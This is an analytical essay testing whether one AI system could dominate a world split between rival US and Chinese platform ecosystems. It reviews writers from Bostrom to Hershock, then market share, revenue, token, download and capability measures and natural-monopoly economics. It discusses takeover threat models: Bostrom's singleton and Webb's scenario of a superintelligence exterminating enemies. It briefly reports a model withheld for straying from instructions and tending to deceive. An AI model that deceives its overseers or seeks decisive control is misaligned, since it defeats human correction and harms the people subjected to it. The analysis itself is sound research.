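# Could one AI system come to dominate a world split between rival technology platforms, and whose values would it carry?

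## The claim, its origins and the terms needed to judge it

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most advanced artificial intelligence. They compete as platform ecosystems, which are groups of linked products, data, cloud services and developers organised around one company or one country's companies. For example, Google's search engine, phone software and cloud service form an ecosystem with the outside developers who build on them. Since the late 2010s, some writers have argued that competition between ecosystems could end with one AI system far ahead of the others. They add that its rules might not respect liberal-democratic norms, meaning individual rights, free expression, pluralism, and people in power who are accountable and can be removed.

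The claim is really a chain of five conditions, and each needs its own test.

1. Some input gives the leading developer an advantage that grows by itself. The input could be user data, through a data feedback loop: more users give more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. It could also be sheer size, if AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could. The tests are in "Whether costs favour a single supplier" and "Whether user data gives the leader a lasting advantage".
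2. The advantage outruns imitation. A fast follower is a developer that matches the frontier (the most capable models that exist at a given time) some months later and at much lower cost. A leader might shake off fast followers through an intelligence feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The test is in "Whether AI that improves AI could put one developer out of reach".
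3. The advantage crosses the borders between ecosystems, so that a system which wins in the United States also wins in China, or the reverse. The test is in "Whether national borders keep the market divided".
4. Whoever builds the winner sets its values, and with them its governance norms: the rules on what the system may say and do, who may use it, who can inspect it and who can change it. The tests are in "How to measure the values an AI model carries" and "Who decides a model's values and rules of use".
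5. Those values spread to the people who use the system, and they persist. At the extreme lies value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change for a long time. The test is in "Whether a dominant system's values would spread and last".

The chance that all five conditions hold is lower than the chance of the least likely one. If, for illustration, each has a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times, or about 17 per cent. But estimating each condition in isolation and multiplying the results gives too low an answer if a single event could bring about several of them at once. An AI that greatly accelerated AI research, for example, might satisfy the first and second together. The remaining conditions can also still matter if one fails. If the third fails, the fourth and fifth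 could still hold inside each ecosystem, which would leave two systems with two sets of values, each dominant in its own ecosystem.

### How developers make and run a model

The AI systems at issue today are mostly foundation models, large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A language model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with whatever a user types. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the actual one, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions on thousands of specialised chips, the predictions become good enough for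 the model to write, translate and program. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses and what it favours. People write sample answers, rank the model's own answers, or draw up principles for good ones, and further training moves the weights towards the behaviour they prefer.

Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a request. Each request uses computing power but normally leaves the weights unchanged, so the data feedback loop works only if the developer keeps records of conversations and later trains on them. Many developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others make an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the weights, run the model and modify it. A developer cannot take back weights that others have copied, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can repeat the post-training with different aims.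 Open-weight releases matter for the second condition because they make imitation cheaper, and for the fourth because the builder of a model may lose control over its values.

### Bostrom's singleton

The idea of a single winner is older than the rivalry between platforms. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) borrowed the set theory term for a set with only one member to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

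The definition allows for many kinds of agency. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all count. Bostrom even counts a moral code, if everyone enforced it on everyone else and it coordinated behaviour across all of society. A singleton may contain any number of independent people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, since it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

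Bostrom argued that an agency with a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), could create a singleton by using its superiority to stop others from catching up. This differs from a lead that grows by itself, because the leader acts against its rivals. He also explained why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. A badly run state may lose ground to competitors or fall to an invader, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no other societies outside it to provide these checks. He thought it might remain stable forever if surveillance and related technologies became good enough.

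Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical movement from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This loose extrapolation over thousands of years lends little support to any forecast about AI companies. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* tied the concept more closely to machines and argued that a superintelligence could form a singleton. The earlier note contains nothing about user data, technology companies or China, which entered the argument from elsewhere.

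### Data as oil, and the two blocs

Kai-Fu Lee set out the economic argument in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times article of June 2017. Lee, who had run Google's business in China and by then headed a venture capital firm, described AI as an industry in which "strength begets strength": more data makes a better product, a better product collects more data, and the data attracts talent, which improves the product again. He thought Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were already benefiting from this cycle. He expected American businesses to dominate the developed markets and some developing ones, and Chinese companies to win most of the developing world, with no single company beating the other six. Other countries, he said, would have to bargain with whichever country supplied most of their AI software, the United States or China, and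 would become its economic dependents. He set general AI aside because he thought it might not arise for hundreds of years, if ever.

His book *AI Superpowers* followed in September 2018. In *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Pressman and Chandler (2018) summarized its outlook for Fortune readers: China would overtake the United States within a decade, and smaller countries would align with one or the other in "rival techno-blocs". Lee's comparison of data with oil was the popular slogan at the time, and the Asia Society used it in the title of *Data Is the New Oil. And China Is the New Saudi Arabia* (2018).

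Lee explained the reasoning behind the slogan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public conversation about the book. Deep learning, the technique behind the AI of the 2010s, used a huge amount of data to train a system for a single domain, such as recognising faces or choosing advertisements. Because the technique was widely known, companies had to collect more data to do better. Chinese companies had perhaps three to four times as many users as American ones, and three to four times as much data on each user, because people in China paid, shopped, ordered meals and hired bicycles through their phones. Lee multiplied the two to get roughly a tenfold advantage in data. The United States had ten times as many of the very best researchers, but he thought this mattered less once the main task was to apply a known method.

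The tenfold figure deserves some caution because Lee offered it as a rough estimate, without a source for either factor, and his firm invested almost exclusively in China. His argument also assumed that no successor to deep learning was on its way. He acknowledged that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead any new breakthrough. Large language models still use deep learning, so they are not strictly a successor. But a single model can work across many domains, while earlier systems were each limited to a narrow one, and American companies brought these models to a mass public first. Even if user data gave a lasting advantage in 2018, it may not do so under these conditions.

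Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who writes on technology and government, brought politics into the debate with *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order*, published in Foreign Affairs in July 2018. He argued that AI could let authoritarian states grow rich without freeing their people, which political theorists had long thought impossible. A state could censor selectively, curbing political discussion while letting economically useful information flow. It could also combine tax returns, medical and bank records, location data and camera footage to predict who was likely to dissent, and people who knew about the predictions would start to censor themselves. Wright called this digital authoritarianism and listed countries that had already bought or copied parts of the Chinese model, including Thailand, Vietnam, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

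Wright expected a long contest between social systems, comparable to the twentieth-century one between liberal democracy, fascism and communism, and did not predict a Chinese victory. He thought liberal democracies were unlikely to be won over, and that countries with strong traditions of individual liberty would probably take the technology in one direction and other countries in another. He distinguished this subject from the fear of an AI that escapes human control. His article is relevant to the fifth condition because it describes norms that spread with exported technology, but its argument does not require a single winning system.

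Amy Webb, a futurist at New York University, came closest to the whole claim in *The Big Nine* (2019). Her nine companies were Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple in the United States and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent in China. According to Science News' *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*, she argues that market forces drive the American companies, while the Chinese companies serve the will of their government. In *China and the AI Edge*, an extract from the book, Webb wrote that no other country had as much data as China and that Beijing was already using it to govern. The authorities in the city of Rongcheng gave each of 740,000 adults 1,000 points, then adjusted the total according to behaviour, deducting five points for running a traffic light. Tanzania had adopted many Chinese data policies after receiving technical help. However, Webb treats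 the export of social scoring itself as a "what if", and evidence of exported censorship is not evidence that scoring will follow.

Amy Webb's *The Big Nine* sets out three scenarios for the next fifty years, and a single winner emerges in the worst of them. According to VentureBeat's review, *Amy Webb's The Big Nine predicts the impact of AI* (2019), China first builds an artificial general intelligence that controls most of the world's population, and later a superintelligent system that exterminates its enemies. The group AI and Faith quotes the closing words, in which the new order is "brutal, irreversible, and absolute". This would be a bad singleton, in Bostrom's sense of the term. Webb wrote the scenario to make readers think about a possibility, and she also described an optimistic and a pragmatic future, so it is wrong to cite her as predicting Chinese world domination. The VentureBeat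 reviewer thought parts of the scenario close to science fiction.

The full claim combines three ideas: a winner that can make itself permanent (Bostrom), a self-reinforcing advantage in data (Lee), and an illiberal model of government that AI makes workable (Wright). Lee and Wright both expected a divided world.

In *Beyond Digital Competition*, a later critic, Peter Hershock, reconstructs the reasoning behind the race between the United States and China in four steps. First, data is a new factor of production. Second, digital infrastructure is upsetting existing economic and political hierarchies and laying the foundations of a new kind of power. Third, China has advantages in generating and controlling data. Fourth, if any nation got far enough ahead, it would quickly and perhaps irreversibly lock the others out, because the largest networks gain the most as networks grow. The argument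 depends mostly on the fourth step, which does not follow from the first three, since a country may hold an advantage in data for years without it compounding.

Hershock also rejects the comparison between data and oil. Oil is scarce and burning it uses it up, whereas many people can use the same data repeatedly without any loss of quality. This objection is sound, but it refutes only part of Lee's argument. The feedback loop depends on exclusive possession of data, and a company can still refuse to share what it has collected.

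Hershock's two endings of the race are "checkmate", in which one set of digital norms governs the world, and "stalemate", in which the world splits into separate systems. He wants neither. His account of checkmate complicates the fourth condition, because he expects the race to change the competitors' values, so that the winner's values would depend partly on how it won. He thinks an American victory would spread populism, militarism and market individualism more than the liberal ideals the country claims to compete for, and a Chinese victory would spread engineered harmony and hierarchy. He offers no measurements to support these conjectures, but they are a warning against inferring a future system's values from its country's constitution.

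### An early objection to the two-bloc picture

In *Is There an AI Cold War?*, Bryson and Malikova (2021) asked whether the two blocs existed at all. Their doubts began with a chart, circulated at policy conferences, that grouped the world's platform companies by region. An academic had shown twenty Dutch ambassadors a version in which the label "China" covered all the Asian companies, making China look similar in scale to the United States.

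For a more objective list, they used records from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that handles international patent applications. They included every corporation that had registered at least two patents in 2019 in category G06N, which covers many but not all AI techniques. They looked up each company's market value on September 10, 2020, counted subsidiaries' patents under the parent company (DeepMind's went to Alphabet, Google's owner), and sorted the companies into four regions: the United States, China, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world. If the world had two AI powers, two of these regions should have stood out.

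Only one did. The European group was comparable to China in patents. On both measures, the rest of the world outweighed Europe and China together, and the United States outweighed all three other regions combined. Bryson and Malikova concluded that the popular story exaggerated Chinese capacity and undervalued everyone else's. They also suspected, but did not claim to have proved, that some of the talk of an AI cold war served to discourage regulation, since it had spread in the months before the European Union proposed new digital laws in December 2020. Malikova worked for the European Commission's competition department, though the paper states the authors' own views.

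The evidence is narrower than the conclusion may suggest. Some companies avoid patents because a patent discloses the invention, and Apple often prefers secrecy. Market value depends on investment trends and on whether a company lists its shares, so Huawei, which is unlisted, counted towards China's patents but not its market value. A count of international filings also leaves out inventions that a company patents only at home. Bryson and Malikova admit most of this and say they have not proved that there is no new cold war. Their result weakens the picture of two evenly matched blocs, but a world in which one country outweighs all the others is, if anything, closer to having a single winner. The data also describe whole companies in 2019 and 2020, before foundation models reached a mass market.

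The two-bloc view persisted despite the objection. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) write in *The AI Divide* that the United States and China will control the future of AI. They first cite the two countries' combined 70 percent share of the world's top machine-learning researchers and 90 percent share of its computing power, whereas Lee's 2018 case rested on data. The combined figures don't show how each share is divided between the two countries, since 90 percent could mean 85 and 5 or 45 and 45.

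### What "dominate" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "dominance" for three outcomes. Market dominance means that one system has most of the use or revenue while rivals of similar ability exist. Google dominates web search in this sense, since Microsoft's Bing does much the same job for far fewer people. A market can reach this state by tipping, when a small lead starts to grow by itself until one supplier has most of the customers. Capability dominance means that one system is so far ahead that no rival can do what it does. From 1945 until August 1949, for example, only the United States had atomic bombs. A singleton can prevent challenges to its position, and none has ever existed on a world scale.

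Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for the next. The American nuclear monopoly was a case of capability dominance, and it ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The United States did not, or could not, use its lead to keep others from catching up, and Bostrom's argument depends on the leader doing so. Market dominance is even further from a singleton. Wright recalls Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts, the breakup of AT&T in the 1980s and the limits that regulators placed on Microsoft in the 1990s. A company that a government can break up is not at the top of the world order, however many customers it has. Current shares of use and revenue, the subject of "How to measure whether one system already dominates", can therefore establish market dominance but not a singleton.

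The claim's meaning also depends on whether the supposed winner is a model, a company or a country. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was a single language model. OpenAI has offered several models at once and can give them different rules, and it competes with Google and others within the United States. When Lee wrote that Chinese companies had become industry leaders in face recognition, he named Megvii and SenseTime, two separate businesses. A country can lead in this way while its companies compete for customers. Users then keep some choice between sets of rules, although one government's laws apply to all the companies.

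Releasing a model's weights openly further separates the model's spread from its developer's income and its government's control. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, and American cloud companies were soon offering it to customers from their own servers. If a model like that came to dominate AI use worldwide, its developer might earn little from most of that use, and the Chinese government would have no direct control over the copies running abroad.

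## How to measure whether one system already dominates

Five measures could show whether one AI system leads: how many people use it, how much money it earns, how much text it processes, how often developers download it and build on it, and how much more capable it is than its rivals. At the end of 2026, no system leads on all five, and some of the figures are for companies while others are for single models or whole countries.

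### Weekly users

OpenAI's ChatGPT has the largest reported audience. OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people used it each week and more than 100 million paid for it, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes a Bloomberg report. The paying total, roughly one user in twelve, combines individual subscribers with the seats that businesses buy.

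User counts measure reach, meaning how many people see a system's answers and run into its refusals. Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app had a billion monthly users in August 2026 and that Meta AI had more than a billion in autumn 2025. Neither number is directly comparable with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion, which counts weekly users. But anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week has also used it that month, so its monthly audience must be at least 1.2 billion. That is more than Gemini's, though the size of the gap is unknown.

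If the market were tipping toward one system, the leader would be growing faster than its rivals. Between February and autumn 2026, ChatGPT and Gemini both grew by about a third. ChatGPT went from just over 900 million weekly users to 1.2 billion, and Gemini went from 750 million monthly users (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*, 2026) to a billion.

Many people use several assistants and are counted by each company, so user counts don't give market shares. They also give equal weight to someone who asks one question a week and a programmer who has the model writing code all day. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, so use could grow even while the number of users stays flat. People can also use a language model without opening an assistant. The Decoder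 reported that AI Mode, a part of Google's search engine that answers questions with a language model, had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026. Nobody outside Google knows how many of them also use Gemini, so Google may already reach more people than OpenAI does.

### Revenue

Revenue measures what customers will pay for, so it gives more weight to heavy professional use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leads on this measure. Its regulatory filings gave an annualised revenue of $81 billion on October 31, 2026, up $10 billion in a month, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report that relies on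 unnamed sources. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a projection, and neither company has yet earned that much in a year. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf, and OpenAI leaves such sales out, as Reuters explained in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). OpenAI first indicated to investors that its annualised revenue for September was approaching $70 billion, then told them it was almost $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter said the discrepancy came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Anthropic's figure at the end of September was $71 billion, so it was either about 40 percent ahead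 or roughly level, depending on which OpenAI figure is used.

A measure of dominance should include cloud sales, since customers who buy Claude through Amazon still use Claude. Excluding these sales from both companies' totals might put OpenAI ahead. They made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and at that share, removing them would cut its $71 billion total to about $36 billion. Anthropic's run rate rose in October while OpenAI's stayed flat through November, so Anthropic probably now leads on any method that counts cloud customers.

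Comparing quarterly revenue avoids relying on the projection, though the two companies may still count cloud sales differently. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, up from $6.7 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time in the second quarter, when its revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's, and the ratio was about the same in the third.

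Google is hard to place on this measure because it earns money from its models indirectly. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports that, on Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call, executives credited AI with driving much of the growth in Google's cloud business and with improving its advertising. Alphabet does not record either gain in its accounts as income from Gemini.

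The dominance of open-weight models is even harder to measure. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026), Cynthia Zhang, who founded a Hong Kong venture capital firm, says that Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs Chinese open-weight models for large businesses, has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. The developers of those models may receive none of that money. Zhang also estimates that a leading American model stays highly profitable for only about six months before prices begin to fall. If she is right, high revenue has not given American developers the lasting control over prices that economists expect a dominant supplier to have.

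### Tokens processed

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, usually a word or part of one. Token counts measure how much work a model does, including work for other software that no person sees. The figures in many news reports come from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models and switch easily between them.

Chinese models lead on OpenRouter. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they handled 111.16 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, while American models handled 19.21 trillion. In early August, the totals were 34.25 trillion for Chinese models and 9.17 trillion for American ones, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

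The two national totals for November leave almost 80 trillion tokens, or 38 percent, unaccounted for, apparently because they cover only the nine most used models, six of them Chinese and three American. The October figures in Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* fit this explanation. The five leading Chinese models processed 81.82 trillion tokens that week, out of a Chinese total of 86.74 trillion. The remaining 4.92 trillion could belong to a single Chinese model in ninth place, since it is just below the eighth-place model's 5.02 trillion.

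This affects the size of the Chinese lead, but Chinese models were ahead regardless, because they processed at least 53 percent of the tokens in the November week. If every smaller model on the platform were American, the American share would be 47 percent, and the Chinese lead would shrink from nearly six to one to about 1.1 to one. The true ratio is between those two figures, or higher if many of the smaller models are Chinese.

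OpenRouter also handles only a small part of world use. Its figures exclude requests that customers send directly to a developer or through a cloud company, and all use of consumer apps, as Yicai Global acknowledges. Google alone processes 32 billion tokens a minute through the services that give developers access to its models, according to AdExchanger. That is about 323 trillion a week, or 1.5 times OpenRouter's total, even before adding OpenAI's or Anthropic's direct customers. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) analysed a year of OpenRouter data and found that OpenAI had never ranked first there, probably because most of its customers go to it directly.

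The same analysis shows how quickly a lead on the platform can disappear. Elon Musk's company xAI ranked first from September to November 2025 and then fell out of the top five. Google held first place for four months of the year. DeepSeek dropped to seventh in March 2026 but was first by June. Over the whole year DeepSeek had 16.8 percent of the volume and Anthropic 12.1 percent. But developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and a bank that has built its systems around one supplier probably switches much less often.

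Tokens also differ greatly in price. The bank UBS estimated that Chinese models typically cost 10 to 20 percent as much to use as foreign ones, according to media reports that Global Times cited in August. At those prices, the 111 trillion Chinese tokens would bring in as much money as 11 to 22 trillion American ones, and the American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion. The Chinese models' lead of nearly six to one in tokens could therefore mean roughly equal spending. This is only an approximation, because DeepSeek raised the prices of its flagship models in mid-August and the estimate describes typical prices, not those of these nine models.

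### Downloads and derivative models

Developers of open-weight models often have no record of who uses their models, because the models run on other people's computers. The nearest substitute is activity on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted downloads on the site and derivative models, which people make by training a released model further and uploading the result.

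China's lead looks much larger in the count of derivative models than in the count of downloads. Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and American developers had 15.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, so two-thirds of downloads went to models from neither group. In September 2025, 63 percent of new derivative models were built on a Chinese model. That same month, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. The Stanford researchers cautioned that China's lead was only a year old and could shift again.

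Derivative models are the better evidence that an ecosystem is forming, because someone has worked on each one and may build tools that depend on the same base. But each counts once, whether it is a student's weekend experiment or the flagship model that Singapore's national AI programme is building on Qwen. Downloads are weaker evidence because one copy can serve millions of people while another sits unused, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. Neither count includes ChatGPT, Claude or any other model whose developer keeps the weights private. Hugging Face's counts can therefore show which open-weight family leads, but not whether that family leads the whole market.

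### Capability lead

Measuring a lead in capability requires testing the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can then measure a gap by how long after the leader a follower reaches the same score. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that, by this measure, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 had come from the United States.

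That is a long lead for a country, but several companies may have held it in turn. Counting how often first place changes hands, and how long each company keeps it, would show whether one company dominated. Even a company with Google's resources can fall behind rivals in its own country. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged in July 2026 that Google needed a larger base model to catch up with the leaders, The Decoder reported.

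The seven-month gap may also partly reflect what developers choose to release rather than what each country can build, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Among open-weight models, China was ahead. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best open-weight American model.

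An average of this kind can mislead in several ways. Developers often report their own benchmark results, which the Stanford researchers thought readers should treat with scepticism. A combined score can hide a large lead in one dangerous field, such as hacking. A seven-month gap is also a larger difference in ability when progress is fast. Outsiders can usually test only the models a developer lets them use. TVN24 reported that OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because the model strayed too often from its instructions and tended to deceive. A company that keeps its best model private could be further ahead than any public index shows.

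### Concentration inside and across blocs

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market split equally between two firms scores 5,000 and one split equally among a hundred scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust authorities treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

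The index depends heavily on where one draws the market's borders. Suppose two closed blocs hold 60 and 40 percent of the world market, and in each bloc one firm has 90 percent of sales and a single rival has the rest. Inside either bloc, the index is

90² + 10² = 8,100 + 100 = 8,200.

The same four firms have 54, 6, 36 and 4 percent of the world market, so the world index is

54² + 6² + 36² + 4² = 2,916 + 36 + 1,296 + 16 = 4,264.

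Both blocs have tipped, but the world market has not. The largest firm has little more than half of world sales, and the world index of 4,264 is below the 5,000 of a market with two equal firms. The division into blocs accounts for the whole difference between the bloc and world indexes, since the world index is each bloc's 8,200 multiplied by 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²). The world index is the right one for judging whether a single firm has won everywhere, while the bloc index describes the choice open to customers who cannot buy from the other bloc.

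Whether suppliers are counted by company or by country matters just as much. DeepSeek's two leading models had 38 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the November week, which adds about 1,470 points to the index. Counting all the Chinese developers in the top nine as one supplier gives them a combined share of 53 percent, which adds about 2,800 points. That would make sense if a government directed all of them, but not if they compete for customers.

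The standard formula for the index treats firms as independent even when one owns part of another, so it may understate how concentrated the industry is. Amazon holds nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google around 13 percent, according to Mint, and both also compete with it. A single reading also can't show tipping, which is a change over time. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the whole market, their quarterly revenues would give an index of about 5,350 in the second quarter of 2026 and 5,330 in the third, which is high but not rising.

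### Which measure suits which outcome

The table gives the leader on each measure, using the latest figures above. The last two rows are much older than the others.

| Measure | Leader | Comparison | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week; Gemini has 1 billion a month | Autumn 2026 | IT之家, TVN24 |
| Quarterly revenue | Anthropic | $16.96 billion; OpenAI has about $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Financial Express, The Standard |
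| Tokens on OpenRouter | DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 | 65 trillion of 210 trillion | Week to November 22, 2026 | Yicai Global |
| New derivative models on Hugging Face | Chinese base models | 63 percent of the total | September 2025 | The Decoder |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | American models | Seven months ahead of Chinese models on average | January 2026 | The Decoder |

The best evidence of market dominance is each system's share of use and revenue, tracked over time within a market where customers can realistically switch. The number of users matters more for judging influence over people, while revenue matters more for judging economic power. Token counts would be a good measure of use if every large developer published them on the same basis, but OpenRouter's sample is too small and unusual to represent worldwide use. On current figures, no system has most of the world's use or revenue,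 although one could still dominate a particular country or line of work.

Capability dominance requires a different test, because a developer could have it with few customers or none. The test is to find an important task that only one system can do and measure the time until a second system can do it. Epoch's lag helps to estimate that time. The lag has never exceeded 14 months, which suggests that Chinese developers have so far caught up with each American advance, for reasons discussed in "Whether costs favour a single supplier". A lag that kept widening would be a warning sign of capability dominance.

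None of the five measures can detect a singleton. That would take evidence on whether the leader could stop rivals from buying chips, hiring researchers or releasing models, and whether any government could still stop the leader. Anthropic, which is first in revenue, is far from that position and depends on two of its competitors, Amazon and Google, for computing. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, under agreements with suppliers that include both companies, according to Financial Express.

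## Whether costs favour a single supplier

The formal test for a natural monopoly compares the costs of one supplier with those of two. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a firm can supply a quantity Q, and divide that quantity between two firms as Q1 and Q2. The industry is a natural monopoly if

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

however one divides the quantity. A cost function with this property is subadditive.

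A language model seems to pass the test easily. Suppose training costs F, each answer costs c, and two developers answer Q1 and Q2 requests. Each must train a model, so together they pay 2F + c(Q1 + Q2). A single developer answering all the requests would pay F + c(Q1 + Q2), which is less by F, whatever the size of F. One model can also do many kinds of work, from copyediting to checking computer code, so a developer that already has one can enter a new line of business for little more money. Economists call this an economy of scope.

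Falling prices, rather than the waste of paying twice for training, drive a competitor out. If customers see two models as interchangeable, each developer gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to the running cost c, and at that price neither recovers what it spent on training. Eventually one gives up and the survivor can raise its price. This happens only if the products are interchangeable and training costs are large relative to the market's revenue, and the formula guarantees neither. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that airlines and power plants also combine high fixed costs with low running costs, yet turned out not to be natural monopolies.

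### The case for concentration, and what changed by 2024

Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, applied the test to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). In the passages that Goldstein and Salib quote, he reasons that training is expensive compared with answering a query, so the average computing cost of a query should keep falling as use grows. He also concedes that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating it wastes less, and that rivals can coexist when their products differ. For example, one music service might recommend songs of a similar genre, and another songs with similar lyrics.

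Large language models made it harder to argue that AI development was cheap. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and forecasters expected future training runs to cost $1 billion. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that such costs keep new firms out. They wanted governments to act before a monopolist became established enough to fight regulation. Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of the research organisation RAND also examined whether the market favours a single supplier, in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). Goldstein and Salib note that all this work came before DeepSeek's cheap models.

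In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought the market for the most capable models tended strongly towards natural monopoly, because scarce talent, data and computing power added to the cost of training. Behind the frontier they expected intense competition, much of it from open-weight models. They were responding to a memo, leaked in May 2023, in which a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier to protect it. OpenAI was clearly ahead at the time with GPT-4.

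That lead did not last. By November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra published a much revised version as *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The top model was 37 points ahead of the runner-up, so users would prefer its answer about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs.

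Revenue was much more concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Google took 7 percent. Korinek and Vipra no longer described a single technological leader, but they still worried about costs and asked how a fiercely competitive market might tip towards a single supplier.

### Forces that could tip the market

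They model tipping on the history of digital platforms in the early 2000s. Many companies entered and lost money for years, each hoping to be the only one left. When the losses became unsustainable, most failed or withdrew, and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

Scale is the force closest to the formal test. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If the market stays the same size while the cost of a competitive model triples, it can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra suggest that developers' awareness of this led to several unusual deals in 2024. Microsoft, for example, hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a rival developer, and paid $650 million for a licence instead of buying the company.

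Network effects are weaker for AI systems than for social networks, because one ChatGPT user gains little directly when another joins. Users could still benefit each other indirectly through the data they leave behind, which is the subject of "Whether user data gives the leader a lasting advantage". Korinek and Vipra also list the intelligence feedback loop, which may be stronger than any of the other forces and has its own section.

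People tend to keep using the AI system they already have. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for one assistant has little reason to pay for a second, and a business may have to rewrite software built around one developer's model in order to switch. The record since 2024 suggests that consumers are more likely than businesses to stay with what they use. ChatGPT has kept the largest reported audience, but Anthropic, which started far behind, overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in 2026.

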